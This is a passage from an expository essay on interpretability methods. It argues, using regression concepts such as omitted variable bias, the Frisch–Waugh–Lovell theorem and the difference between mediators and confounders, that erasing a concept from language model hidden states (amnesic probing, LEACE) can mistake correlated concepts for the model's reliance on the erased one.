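# Inferring that a model uses a concept from its behavior after the concept is erased

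## The question and the experiment

A neural network that processes language turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, transforms those numbers over a series of layers, and computes its output from the final layer's numbers. Interpretability researchers study what happens in between, and they often want to know whether a network relies on some familiar property of the text. For example, a network that fills in missing words might first determine whether the gap calls for a noun or a verb, or it might use only word associations.

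One way to test whether a network uses a property is to delete that property from its internal representations and see how the output changes. If the network predicts words worse once part of speech is gone, that looks like evidence that it was using part of speech. The deletion takes a few lines of linear algebra. Interpreting the result is harder, because properties of text are correlated. The word "the" is a determiner, and it is also short, very frequent and usually followed by a noun or an adjective. An edit that removes the information that it is a determiner may also remove some of these other properties. Economists face a similar problem when they estimate the effect of one variable from data in which several vary together, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

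### Hidden states, concepts and probes

A *hidden state*, written h, is the vector of numbers a network computes for an input at a given layer. Most of the early work in this area examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. At each layer, BERT has a hidden state of 768 numbers for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Information about a word, such as whether it is a noun, is usually spread over many of these numbers rather than held in a single one.

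A *concept*, written z, is a labeled property of the input that the model may or may not use, such as part of speech, tense, or whether a word opens a phrase. The labels come from outside the network, typically from linguists' annotations, so the network may not sort words the same way.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs labeled sentences through the network, stores the hidden state of each word, and fits the classifier to the pairs of state and label. The network itself stays untouched. The usual choice is a linear probe, which gives each possible label k a score

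$$s_k = a_k^\top h + b_k,$$

a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, and predicts the label with the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on words it has not seen. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces the first studies of this kind to 2015.

A linear probe on BERT's hidden states identifies coarse part of speech (twelve categories, such as noun, verb and determiner) correctly about 92 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for always guessing the most common category. This shows that a simple rule can recover part of speech from the hidden states. A poor score would have been less conclusive, because the information might still be there in a form too complicated for the probe.

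### What a successful probe leaves open

The network contributes only its hidden states to the probe's success. Belinkov points out that researchers train the network on one task and then train the probe on another, and the original task plays no role in that second step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists several ways a good probe score can mislead. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Or the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept, as word frequency correlates with part of speech.

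Researchers usually want to establish *reliance*, meaning that the model's behavior depends on its representation of z itself and not only on things that occur with z. The second half of that definition causes most of the difficulty later on.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a concept can be present in a network that does not rely on it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it could not help with the task. They then probed these networks for tense on sentences in which it did vary. For the simplest architecture they tested, the probe was right 82.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50 percent for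 guessing.

Much of the surplus came from the word vectors used to initialize the networks. Other researchers had already built these vectors from large amounts of text, and they contained information about tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, in a comparison on the full training data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from about 84 to about 60 percent for the same architecture. This mundane explanation would apply to almost any modern model, because a network trained on one task and adapted to another starts the second with a great deal of information that task may never require.

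*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found the same gap in very small networks trained to close nested brackets in the right order. In the harder versions of the task, a probe could estimate from the hidden states how deeply nested each position was (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth), but removing the directions the probe had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the network's attention to the matching open bracket eliminated almost all of the accuracy. However, edits at another point in the computation indicated that depth does help steer that attention, so the network failed to use depth only at the place where the directions were removed.

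*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. It broke the model's hidden states into thousands of features and ranked them once by how strongly a probe for truth weighted them and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answers were to them. Twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing sets of features that ranked high in both flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on the size of the set. Removing features that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6 percent.

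### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) gave the field its standard test for whether a model relies on a concept. Others had already used probes to alter hidden states, but Elazar and colleagues turned removing a concept into a general procedure with its own checks. They applied it to BERT in the following steps.

First they took English text in which annotators had labeled every word for a concept such as part of speech. They ran the text through BERT and collected each word's hidden state at the last layer. A linear probe could predict the labels from these hidden states, which confirmed that they contained information about the concept to erase.

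Then they carried out an *erasure*, an edit of the hidden states after which a stated class of probes can no longer predict the concept. The fitted function that makes this edit is called an *eraser*. To build theirs, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until the newest probe did no better than guessing the most common label. They noted that their method only addresses linear probes.

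Next they passed the edited hidden states to BERT's *readout*, the part of the model that turns the hidden state into behavior, here a prediction of the word. They kept the readout frozen as originally trained. If they had retrained it on the edited states, it could have learned to compensate for the erased information, and the experiment would then have tested a new model.

Last, they compared the share of words BERT predicted correctly before and after the erasure. As a baseline, they also removed the same number of random directions, the simplest case of a *comparison erasure*. They then gave the erased label back to BERT to see whether accuracy recovered.

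In the main version of the experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. This made the task close to copying, which is why the starting accuracy is so high. The table gives the percentage of words or labels predicted correctly for each of the six concepts.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
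| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity type | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Phrase start | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Phrase end | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest positive case. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while erasing as many random directions lowered it by between 4 and 5. In a second version, Elazar and colleagues hid the word so that BERT had to guess it from context. Accuracy fell from 56.98 to 33.28, compared with 54.55 for random removal. Accuracy on determiners dropped from 82 to 17 percent, while nouns lost less than nine points. Where the text had "and", "of" and "a", the edited model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final". A model without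 information about which kind of word belongs in a slot might well make such errors.

By contrast, erasing information about whether a word starts a phrase did not hurt word prediction. Accuracy was 94.21 percent afterward, slightly higher than before, and the probabilities the model assigned to possible words barely changed. Yet before the erasure, a probe could tell whether a word started a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for guessing. Elazar and colleagues concluded that this part of the model doesn't use phrase boundaries, and guessed that earlier layers do. Erasing phrase starts in the middle layers, with the word hidden, did a little harm, which gives their guess some support.

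Elazar and colleagues also concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a concept's importance to the model. The paper gives the rank correlation as 8.5, with a p-value of 0.871. Since a rank correlation cannot exceed 1, the figure must be 0.085, and ranking the table's six rows by hand gives the same magnitude. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because with only six concepts a rank correlation has to reach almost 0.9 before the usual test counts it as significant, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The six drops are also not on the same scale, because the eraser removed 22 directions in one case and 738 of BERT's 768 in another. Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that this is an obstacle to ranking concepts by importance. The phrase-start row supports their case better than the correlation does, since a single concept that is plainly readable and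 makes no difference when erased is enough to show that being readable does not imply being used.

### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the argument from the part-of-speech result to reliance looks like this:

1. The edit removed the concept from the hidden states.
2. The edit removed nothing else that the model uses.
3. The model's behavior changed.
4. So the model relied on the concept.

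The third premise is a measurement that anyone with the model can repeat. The first premise matters less here than it seems to, because if an eraser removes only part of a concept and nothing else, a drop in accuracy is still evidence that the model relies on it. Incomplete removal is a problem when behavior stays the same, because the model may be using whatever the eraser missed. Barez and colleagues add that behavior can also stay the same because the network has a spare copy of the information elsewhere.

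A positive finding therefore depends on the second premise, which can fail in two ways. An eraser that deletes a third of the available directions, as happened with coarse part of speech, may do general damage, which removing random directions helps to measure. An eraser may also remove a *correlated concept*, w, another property that tends to occur with z and that the model may use instead. Removing random directions doesn't guard against this, because they have no special connection with w. Elazar and colleagues noted that a probe can rely on any feature that tends to occur with the label, and they asked readers to be careful with causal interpretations of their results.

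In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) turned the first two premises into quantities, completeness and selectivity. They measured both for several kinds of edit in BERT and found that no method achieved both at once.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, then reran the part-of-speech experiment with the original eraser and two more precise ones. The original eraser, which removed 240 directions this time, lowered word prediction from 94.12 to 72.95, a drop of about 21 points. The newer ones removed twelve directions, one for each part of speech, and lowered it only to 86.87 and 90.18, drops of about 7 and 4 points. Since all three erasers reduced a part-of-speech probe to roughly chance level, the simplest explanation is that most of the original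 drop came from other things the first eraser had destroyed.

A real effect remains. Removing twelve random directions had almost no effect, while the two precise erasers still hurt performance on determiners and conjunctions far more than on nouns. The phrase-start result has not been retested this way because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data. The 2021 figures are therefore best treated as historical. Researchers still use the design, but 32 points is not a sound measure of how much BERT relies on part of speech.

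### Four terms from regression

Regression summarizes how one quantity varies with others across a set of cases. Its simplest form fits a straight line. Four of its terms are enough to describe what can go wrong with the second premise.

A *coefficient* is the slope of the line, the amount by which the outcome differs, on average, when the other quantity is one unit higher. In an example from the economist Scott Cunningham's lecture slides, regressing the prestige of jobs on their income alone gives a coefficient of 1.080, so a job one unit higher in income is on average 1.080 units higher in prestige.

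A *residual* is a value minus the line's prediction for it. For example, a line might predict each job's income from the education of the people who do it. If crane operators earn more than predicted, their job has a positive income residual, and if librarians earn less than predicted, theirs has a negative one.

*Holding a variable fixed* means comparing cases that are alike in that variable. Well-paid jobs also tend to go to people with more schooling, so part of the 1.080 may be due to education. When Cunningham adds education to the regression, the coefficient on income falls to 0.599, which is the difference in prestige between jobs that differ by one unit of income and have the same education. Education is now a *control variable*, a variable held fixed in a regression. The regression holds it fixed without changing anyone's schooling, by subtracting from income the part that education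 predicts. Regressing prestige on the income residuals alone gives 0.599 again.

*Omitted variable bias* is the error in a coefficient caused by leaving out a variable related to both the regressor (here income) and the outcome. *Omitted Variable Bias*, a chapter of an online econometrics text, gives the standard example, a regression of test scores on class size across school districts. Districts with large classes may also have many pupils who are still learning English, and those pupils tend to score lower whatever the size of their class. If the regression omits the share of English learners, the coefficient on class size will partly reflect their lower scores. Collecting data from more districts does not remove the bias, because large classes and high shares of English learners go together in the new districts too.

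The error equals the omitted variable's coefficient times the slope of the omitted variable on the included one. In Cunningham's data, education has a coefficient of 0.546 and rises by about 0.88 for each unit of income. The product is 0.48, which is the gap between income's coefficient without education in the regression (1.080) and with it (0.599). If either factor were zero, leaving education out would cause no error.

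An erasure experiment can go wrong in the same way, with the concept z corresponding to class size and a correlated concept w to the English learners. If w tends to occur with z, an eraser fitted to z can also remove part of w. If the readout uses w, that loss accounts for part of the fall in accuracy. This parallel follows from the definitions and is not a result from Elazar and colleagues.

Omitted variable bias can arise in erasure even though erasure is an experiment, in which the researcher changes the network. *Introductory Econometrics* ties the bias to economists mostly having to work with observed data because they cannot run experiments. In erasure, the researcher intervenes on the hidden state, a vector of numbers, but draws a conclusion about a concept. The eraser connects the two, and researchers fit it to ordinary text, in which z and w go together just as class size and English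 learners do.

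## Reading the erasure as a regression

An eraser removes a concept by subtracting something from each hidden state. How much it subtracts depends on how the hidden states vary with the concept in the text the researcher used to fit the eraser. When the concept labels are available, the subtraction is exactly the calculation that turned income into income residuals in the job-prestige example.

### The smallest edit that removes a concept

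Suppose a researcher knows the true label z of every word and wants to change the hidden states as little as possible, on the condition that a linear probe trained on the edited states does no better than guessing. The condition holds when every number in the edited state has zero covariance with z. (The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation.) In a blog post, the research group EleutherAI proved that the smallest such edit is

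$$h' = h - \Sigma_{hz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z]).$$

Here $\Sigma_{hz}$ contains the covariances between the numbers in h and the labels, $\Sigma_{zz}$ contains the variances and covariances of the labels themselves, and $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the average label. The plus sign marks a kind of matrix inverse that still works when some labels are redundant. If the concept is a single number, the product of the two matrices is just Cov(h, z)/Var(z), the slope from regressing each number in h on z. The edited state is therefore the residual from that regression, plus a constant that keeps the average where it was. EleutherAI calls the method *oracle LEACE*, because it needs an oracle that supplies the true label of every word it edits. (LEACE itself, short for least-squares concept erasure, works without labels at that stage.)

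The eraser uses a regression to predict h from z, the reverse of a probe, and keeps the part of h that the regression doesn't predict.

The proof treats each number in h separately. This is possible because the size of the edit, the average squared distance between h and h', is a sum over those numbers, and the condition applies to each of them separately. For each number, the closest variable that is uncorrelated with z is the least-squares residual. Any other candidate differs from the residual by something uncorrelated with z, whereas the residual differs from the original number by a multiple of z. These two differences are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the other candidate is farther from the original number. Because the argument holds for each number separately, the same edit is the smallest however the numbers are weighted.

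Ding (2024) explains in the statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* that regressing a variable on a set of category indicators amounts to subtracting each category's average. So for a concept with several categories, such as part of speech, Oracle LEACE subtracts the average noun state from a noun's hidden state and adds the average state of all words. With two equally common categories, it shifts every state by half the difference between the two category averages.

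The average noun state differs from the average determiner state in everything that tends to distinguish nouns from determiners, including word length and frequency if the network represents them. Subtracting the averages removes all of these differences, not only the difference in part of speech.

### Refitted and frozen readouts

In the jobs example, income had the same coefficient in the regression that included education as in the regression on income residuals alone. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the two coefficients are always equal. To get the coefficients on h in a regression of an outcome on both h and z, one can regress h on z, keep the residuals, and then regress the outcome on those residuals alone. Taking residuals of the outcome as well does not change the coefficients, but taking residuals of h is essential. The theorem is named after papers from 1933 and 1963, although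 Ding (2020), in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, notes that statisticians have known it since Yule's work in 1907.

Oracle LEACE carries out the first step by regressing h on z and keeping the residuals. What the experiment then measures depends on how the researcher uses the readout. Neither EleutherAI nor Ding draws the conclusions below, which follow from a few lines of algebra.

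If the researcher refits a linear readout by least squares on the erased states, the theorem applies directly. The new readout gets the coefficients it would have had on the original states with z as a control variable. It measures how well the rest of the hidden state predicts the target among words that are alike in z. This depends on the information in the hidden states and the target, not on the original readout.

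If the readout stays frozen, its weights do not adjust. Write the model's output as $y = b^\top h$, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Apply the same weights to the erased state, and for a single numeric concept the new output is

$$y' = y - s\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z]), \qquad s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

The weights b combine the covariances of the individual numbers with z into the covariance of the output with z, so h drops out of the formula. The remaining quantity, s, is the slope from regressing the model's output on z with nothing else held fixed. Textbooks call this a *short regression*, as opposed to a *long regression* that includes the other relevant variables.

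So with a frozen linear readout, you can get the result of the erasure without erasing anything, by regressing the original outputs on the labels. The mean squared change in the output is s² times the variance of z, and as a share of the output's variance it equals the squared correlation between output and label.

Now suppose that the output depends on two properties, the concept z and a correlated concept w:

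$$y = \beta_z z + \beta_w w.$$

If z and w both have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the short-regression slope is

$$s = \beta_z + \rho\,\beta_w.$$

This is the omitted variable formula, also called Cochran's formula. Reliance on z depends only on β_z, but the erasure experiment measures β_z + ρβ_w.

Retraining the readout changes its predictions only when the target comes from outside the model, as the correct word does. If the researcher trains the new readout to reproduce the model's original output, least squares gives the same predictions as the frozen readout, because the part of y that erasure removed is a multiple of z and the erased states have no linear relation to z. Retraining therefore doesn't separate β_z from ρβ_w either.

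### An example with two numbers

The problem can arise in a hidden state with as few as two coordinates, h = (z, w). We can think of z as marking determiners and w as measuring how short a word is. We rescale both to mean 0 and variance 1 and set their correlation to 0.6, since determiners tend to be short.

Regressing each number on z gives slopes of 1 and 0.6. Oracle LEACE therefore produces

$$h' = (0,\; w - 0.6z).$$

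A word with z = 1 and w = 1 ends up at (0, 0.4). The edit removes the determiner mark and the 0.6 units of shortness that the mark predicts.

The table compares this full erasure with a cruder edit that sets the first number to zero and leaves the second alone. The last two columns give the mean squared change in the output, which is (β_z + 0.6β_w)² for full erasure and β_z² for the cruder edit.

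| What the readout uses | β_z | β_w | Full erasure of z | Deleting only the z coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z alone | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| w alone | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Both, same direction | 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Both, opposite directions | 0.6 | −1 | 0 | 0.36 |

In the second row, the model uses only shortness. Its output is w before the erasure and w − 0.6z afterward. The difference, 0.6z, has a mean square of 0.36, which is 36 percent of the original output's variance of 1. The readout gives z a weight of zero, so this change is not evidence that the model relies on z.

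Deleting only the z coordinate gives the right answer here, but it doesn't erase the concept, because a probe can still predict z from w, explaining 36 percent of the variance of z. A skeptic could therefore say that the model could still use the concept. The edit is also possible only because the example gives z its own coordinate. In a real network, most of the difficulty is finding the weighted sum that carries z and nothing else.

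The size of the effect is no more reliable than its presence as a guide to how a model uses z. Full erasure has the same effect on the model in the third row as on the model that uses z alone, though the third-row model's weight on z is less than half as large.

The fourth row shows the opposite error. The readout gives z a weight of 0.6, yet full erasure leaves the output unchanged for every word because the two parts of the edit cancel. Setting the first number to zero takes 0.6z away from the output. Subtracting 0.6z from the second number, which has a weight of −1, adds 0.6z back.

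The exact cancellation, which requires β_z to equal −0.6β_w, may be less contrived than it looks. The model's output, 0.6z − w, is the shortness expected from the word's class minus its actual shortness, so it measures how long the word is for its class. Any output that compares a word with others of its class depends on the class but is uncorrelated with it, and such comparisons seem ordinary for a network to compute. Partial cancellation is likely to be more common still, because it happens whenever β_z and ρβ_w have opposite signs.

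The estimated effect can also have the wrong sign. If β_z is 0.3 and β_w is −1, the short-regression slope is −0.3. Raising z alone would raise this model's output, but the erasure result suggests that raising z would lower the output. Ding treats such reversals as the continuous version of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship changes sign once another variable enters the regression. A researcher who reports only the size of the change would not notice the reversal.

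### Why no eraser can spare a correlated concept

A more precise eraser cannot help with w, though it does help with other kinds of damage. The precise erasers of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues avoided most of the harm caused by deleting 240 directions.

Suppose that after some edit the readout could still recover w exactly, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the edited state. That weighted sum would have a correlation of 0.6 with z, because w does. But if linear probes can no longer predict z, every weighted sum of the edited state has zero covariance with z. So when z and w correlate, no eraser that defeats linear probes for z can leave w intact.

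The argument also gives a lower bound on the damage. The closest variable to w that is uncorrelated with z is w − ρz, which differs from w by a mean square of ρ². In the example, any full erasure of z changes the w coordinate by a mean square of at least 0.36, and a newly fitted linear readout can recover at most 64 percent of the variance of w. The loss is 1 percent of the variance at ρ = 0.1, which most researchers could ignore, but 81 percent at ρ = 0.9.

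A stronger eraser makes the conflict worse. If an edit stops only linear probes from predicting z, a nonlinear function might still recover w intact. No function can do so if the edit stops all probes, because w would help predict z.

Researchers who use erasure for other purposes face the same conflict. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) study how the wording of a text affects its readers, for instance whether a positive product review leads to a purchase. Books and movies may differ both in how often people buy them and in how often their reviews are positive, so the analyst has to adjust for the kind of product, using a numerical representation of the review. That representation also encodes whether the review is positive, which interferes with the adjustment. Neubrander and colleagues reject erasing the sentiment completely, as LEACE would, because anything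 worth adjusting for predicts the sentiment by definition, so complete erasure removes some of that too. They instead mask words such as "loved" and "hated" before computing the representation.

*MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) starts from the same difficulty, that a representation contains many concepts correlated with the one to erase. Its eraser keeps the edited states close to the region that natural inputs occupy, on the hypothesis that this preserves more of the other information. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on nonlinear erasure across text and images. Such a method can reduce avoidable damage, but it can't remove the damage that follows from the correlation itself.

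### Whether the edit is an experiment

A serious objection to reading the erasure as a regression is that this adds nothing, because erasure is already an experiment. The researcher runs the same network on the same sentence twice and changes only the hidden state, so on this view any difference in the output must be an effect of the edit.

The objection is right that the edit causes the change in output. In the second row of the table, subtracting z from the first number and 0.6z from the second changes the output by 0.6z, and no hidden factor could account for that. But it is a mistake to call this the effect of removing z, because the edit changes two numbers, and the researcher obtained one of its two slopes, 0.6, from the correlation between z and w in a collection of text.

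We can test this by changing the text while keeping the same network, whose readout uses only w. If the eraser is fitted to text in which z and w are uncorrelated, the slopes are 1 and 0, and the erasure has no effect on the output. If it is fitted and applied to text in which their correlation is 0.9, the slopes are 1 and 0.9, and the mean squared change in the output is 0.81. The same network has therefore given results of 0, 0.36 and 0.81, although its weight on z was always zero. These differences come from the choice of text, so the experiment does not measure the network's reliance on z.

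When the readout is frozen and linear, the erasure result equals the slope from regressing the model's unedited outputs on the concept labels. The erasure result is therefore no better evidence that the model uses the concept than the slope is.

Social scientists face this problem in experiments with texts. In a survey experiment, respondents might read a randomly chosen description of a political candidate and then rate the candidate, so that the researcher can study the effect of one feature, such as military service. Egami and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, point out that analysts can usually randomize only whole texts and cannot directly manipulate the latent feature that interests them. Randomization identifies the effect of receiving one description rather than another. To attribute that effect to military service, the researcher must also assume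 that any other content that affects the ratings is uncorrelated with the features under study. An erasure experiment needs the same kind of assumption about w.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, come even closer to the present case because they create their texts by editing a language model's internal states. They strengthen one feature inside the model, let it write a comment, and plan to assign the comments to readers at random. They write that steering is "rarely 'surgical'" and is likely to disturb correlated features, so they also use regression to adjust for the rest of the text. Random assignment keeps the groups of readers comparable, while the regression separates the target feature from the features that changed with it.

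Calling z a control variable in a refitted readout can also mislead. Ding warns that the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem is pure algebra, and that algebra alone cannot hold anything constant. The term describes how someone computed the readout's coefficients, and does not imply that anyone varied w while keeping z fixed.

### Erasing before fitting, and fitting before erasing

*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) also applies omitted variable bias to neural networks, but for a different purpose. It considers networks that predict an outcome from inputs such as brain scans. A scan may reveal a person's sex, and sex may be related to alcohol misuse for social reasons. A network given only scans will then assign a higher risk to any brain that looks male, even if the brain shows no sign of a disorder.

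They assume that the expected outcome is the sum of an effect of the input and an effect of the covariate, here sex. Under that assumption, they prove that a network trained on the input alone learns the input's true effect plus an omitted variable bias, which is the average effect of the covariate given the input.

A popular remedy is to make the network's predictions uncorrelated with the covariate. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that this does not in general remove the bias. For example, suppose the input is a single number x, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the covariate z, and both have variance 1. Suppose also that the outcome equals z, so x has no effect. A network trained on x alone learns to predict 0.6x. Subtracting the part of this prediction that z accounts for leaves 0.6(x − 0.6z), which is uncorrelated with z. But this corrected prediction still rises by 0.6 for every unit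 of x, when the true effect is zero.

Reversing the order solves the problem. We first replace x by its residual, x − 0.6z, and then fit the outcome to that residual. The residual is uncorrelated with the outcome, so the fitted slope is zero, which is correct. This is an instance of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Pfeuffer and colleagues recommend a method that follows the same order in the last layer of a network. It regresses the covariates out of both the layer's features and the outcome. It then fits the final weights with a penalty on large weights, using different data from those that trained the earlier layers.

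The two orders match the two kinds of readout. A refitted readout learns its weights after the erasure, so its weights are the coefficients of a regression with a control variable. A frozen readout keeps the weights it learned before the erasure, and the edit changes only the states it reads.

Pfeuffer and colleagues also considered networks constrained from the start of training to make predictions that have no average relationship with the covariate. These networks miss the input's true effect whenever part of that effect runs from the covariate through the input, as when age changes the brain and the changed brain affects the risk. In simulations with artificial images, more data did not remove the bias of networks without control variables. They then used scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict high alcohol consumption, and resampled the training data so that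 age and drinking were strongly related. On test data without that relationship, an ordinary network scored about 0.62 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with about 0.70 after training on balanced data. Controlling for age recovered most of the difference, provided the final weights were fitted to separate data.

However, they use the network to estimate the true effect of an input on an outcome in the world. If the network infers sex from a scan and raises its prediction accordingly, their estimate is wrong. For a researcher studying reliance, that behavior is the finding, and there is no true effect to correct it against. Her outcome is the network's own output, which she can compute for any hidden state. The theorems therefore do not show that erasure experiments fail.

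An output can be uncorrelated with a variable and still depend on it, and this algebraic fact does carry over. It explains why uncorrelated predictions can remain biased in their work, and why erasing z leaves the output 0.6z − w unchanged in the running example.

### Where the argument needs linearity

The formula for the frozen readout requires the output to be a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. This is a reasonable description of how many language models score possible next words from their last hidden state. It doesn't describe the probabilities or the accuracy that researchers derive from those scores, since a score can fall a good deal without changing which word scores highest. When the erasure is in a middle layer, the formula is at best an approximation for small edits, because the readout includes all the later layers.

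With a nonlinear readout, the erasure result and the regression on labels can differ. Suppose the output is w², and z and w follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. The output is then uncorrelated with z, so the linear formula predicts no change. But full erasure replaces w with w − 0.6z, which lowers the average output from 1 to 0.64. The intervention shows a change that the regression misses, but this is still a false positive because the readout does not use z.

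Linearity also limits what the erasure removes. Zero covariance prevents linear probes from detecting z, but other traces of z may remain or even become clearer. For example, suppose a hidden state is a single number, either 0 or 1, and the classes z = 1 and z = 0 are equally common. The state is 1 for three quarters of the words with z = 1 and for one quarter of the words with z = 0, so the best guess at z from this number is right 75 percent of the time. The class averages differ by 0.5, so oracle LEACE lowers every state with z = 1 by 0.25 and raises every state with z = 0 by 0.25, which makes both averages 0.5. But the states with z = 1 are now −0.25 or 0.75, and those with z = 0 are 0.25 or 1.25, so a lookup table can identify the class of every word without error.

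EleutherAI warns that because the edit depends on the label, it can write information about the label into the states. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often became better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends oracle LEACE mainly for frozen models, which cannot learn the new traces. Refitting a linear readout by least squares is also safe, unlike refitting a deep network.

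An eraser whose only input is the hidden state cannot add information in this way. In a second post, EleutherAI showed that the smallest edit such an eraser can make replaces z in the regression with the best estimate of z from h. The slopes become larger because the estimate varies less than the label. But the output of a frozen linear readout still changes only if that output is correlated with z, so both the false positive and the cancellation remain.

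## State the claim, then decide what to hold fixed

Whether losing a concept w along with z spoils an erasure experiment depends on why the two are correlated and on what the researcher wants to claim.

### One change, two verdicts

In the running example, the readout used only w, the shortness of a word, but erasing z, the determiner mark, still changed the output by a mean square of 0.36. This was a false positive because w only co-occurred with z. The network received the word as input and would have represented the word's length the same way even if it had never represented its class.

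Now suppose the word is hidden, as in the second version of the experiment by Elazar and colleagues. An early layer computes from the surrounding text whether the gap calls for a determiner. A later layer estimates how short the missing word is, partly from z and partly from other clues, u:

$$w = 0.6z + 0.8u.$$

If z and u are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, then w also has variance 1, and its correlation with z is again 0.6. The readout still uses only w.

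Erasing z at the early layer turns (z, u) into (0, u), so the later layer computes 0.8u. The output changes by 0.6z for every word, a mean square of 0.36. Erasing z at the later layer, where the hidden state is (z, w), has the same effect on the output. A researcher who records z, w and the output at that layer will find the same variances and covariances as when the word was visible. But this time the network does rely on z, because the output would have been different if the early layer had computed a different z.

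Here w is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause has its effect. When the word was visible, w was a *confounder*, a variable related to both z and the output without being a result of z. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis*, an article on studies of British voting, notes that both kinds of variable are associated with the presumed cause and the outcome. They differ only in whether they lie on the causal pathway between the two. In both versions of the example, regressing the output on z alone gives 0.6, and adding w to the regression gives zero. Zero is the right answer when the word is visible, but when the word is hidden, the output's overall dependence on z is 0.6.

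A real network may combine the two. The correlation is then ρ = m + r, where m is how far w moves when z alone changes inside the network, and r comes from the text. The overall effect of z on the output is β_z + mβ_w, while full erasure measures β_z + (m + r)β_w. If the readout uses only w, with m = 0.4 and r = 0.2, erasure changes the output by a mean square of 0.36, compared with 0.16 for an edit that changes z alone. No regression on z, w and the output can recover this split.

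### What an author may be claiming

"The model relies on part of speech" can mean several things. It may refer to the *total effect* of z, the change in output when z changes and everything that depends on z responds. Or it may refer to the *direct effect*, the change in output when z changes and the other variables are held fixed. With the word hidden, the total effect is 0.6 per unit of z and the direct effect is zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, points out that disabling a component and letting the rest of the network respond measures a total effect.

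Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which other variables are listed. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a network whose input can affect its output only through a set of concept representations, so the input's direct effect is zero by design. In the hidden-word example, a researcher who had never thought of word length would call the whole 0.6 direct.

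Claims also differ in how much of the network and how much text they cover. Each calls for its own edit or comparison:

| Claim | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| The output depends on z by some route | Change z alone and let the later layers respond |
| The output depends on z directly, not through w | Change z and put w back to its original value |
| The model uses z at this layer | Change z at this layer |
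| The model uses z somewhere | Change z in the text, or before the first layer that uses it |
| The result holds for this kind of text | Fit and test the edit on that kind of text |
| The result holds in general | Repeat the test on text where z and w are more, less or not at all related |

The choice of layer can reverse the answer. In the hidden-word example, changing only the z coordinate alters the output at the early layer but not at the later one, because by then the network has already computed w. This may be why erasing phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer did no harm.

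The choice of text matters more when the word is visible, because the erasure result then varies with the correlation between class and length in the text. When the word is hidden, the 0.6 is part of the network's weights and doesn't change with the text. Erasing z at the early layer will recover the 0.6 as long as z is unrelated to the other clues.

None of these edits shows what the network does with z. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents a general theory of when a simple causal model describes a network, makes this point about erasure. An erasure experiment tests whether a network uses a concept, but the simple model that describes the experiment has no variable for the concept's values.

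Published claims are often vaguer than the table requires. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports, for instance by describing probe results with verbs that suggest a causal role. This was a pilot study that relied on the researchers' own judgment of how strong a claim each verb makes, so they describe the gaps as potential. They attribute them to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. An author can avoid the problem by naming the edit instead of relying on a verb such as "uses" or "encodes".

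### Confounders and mediators

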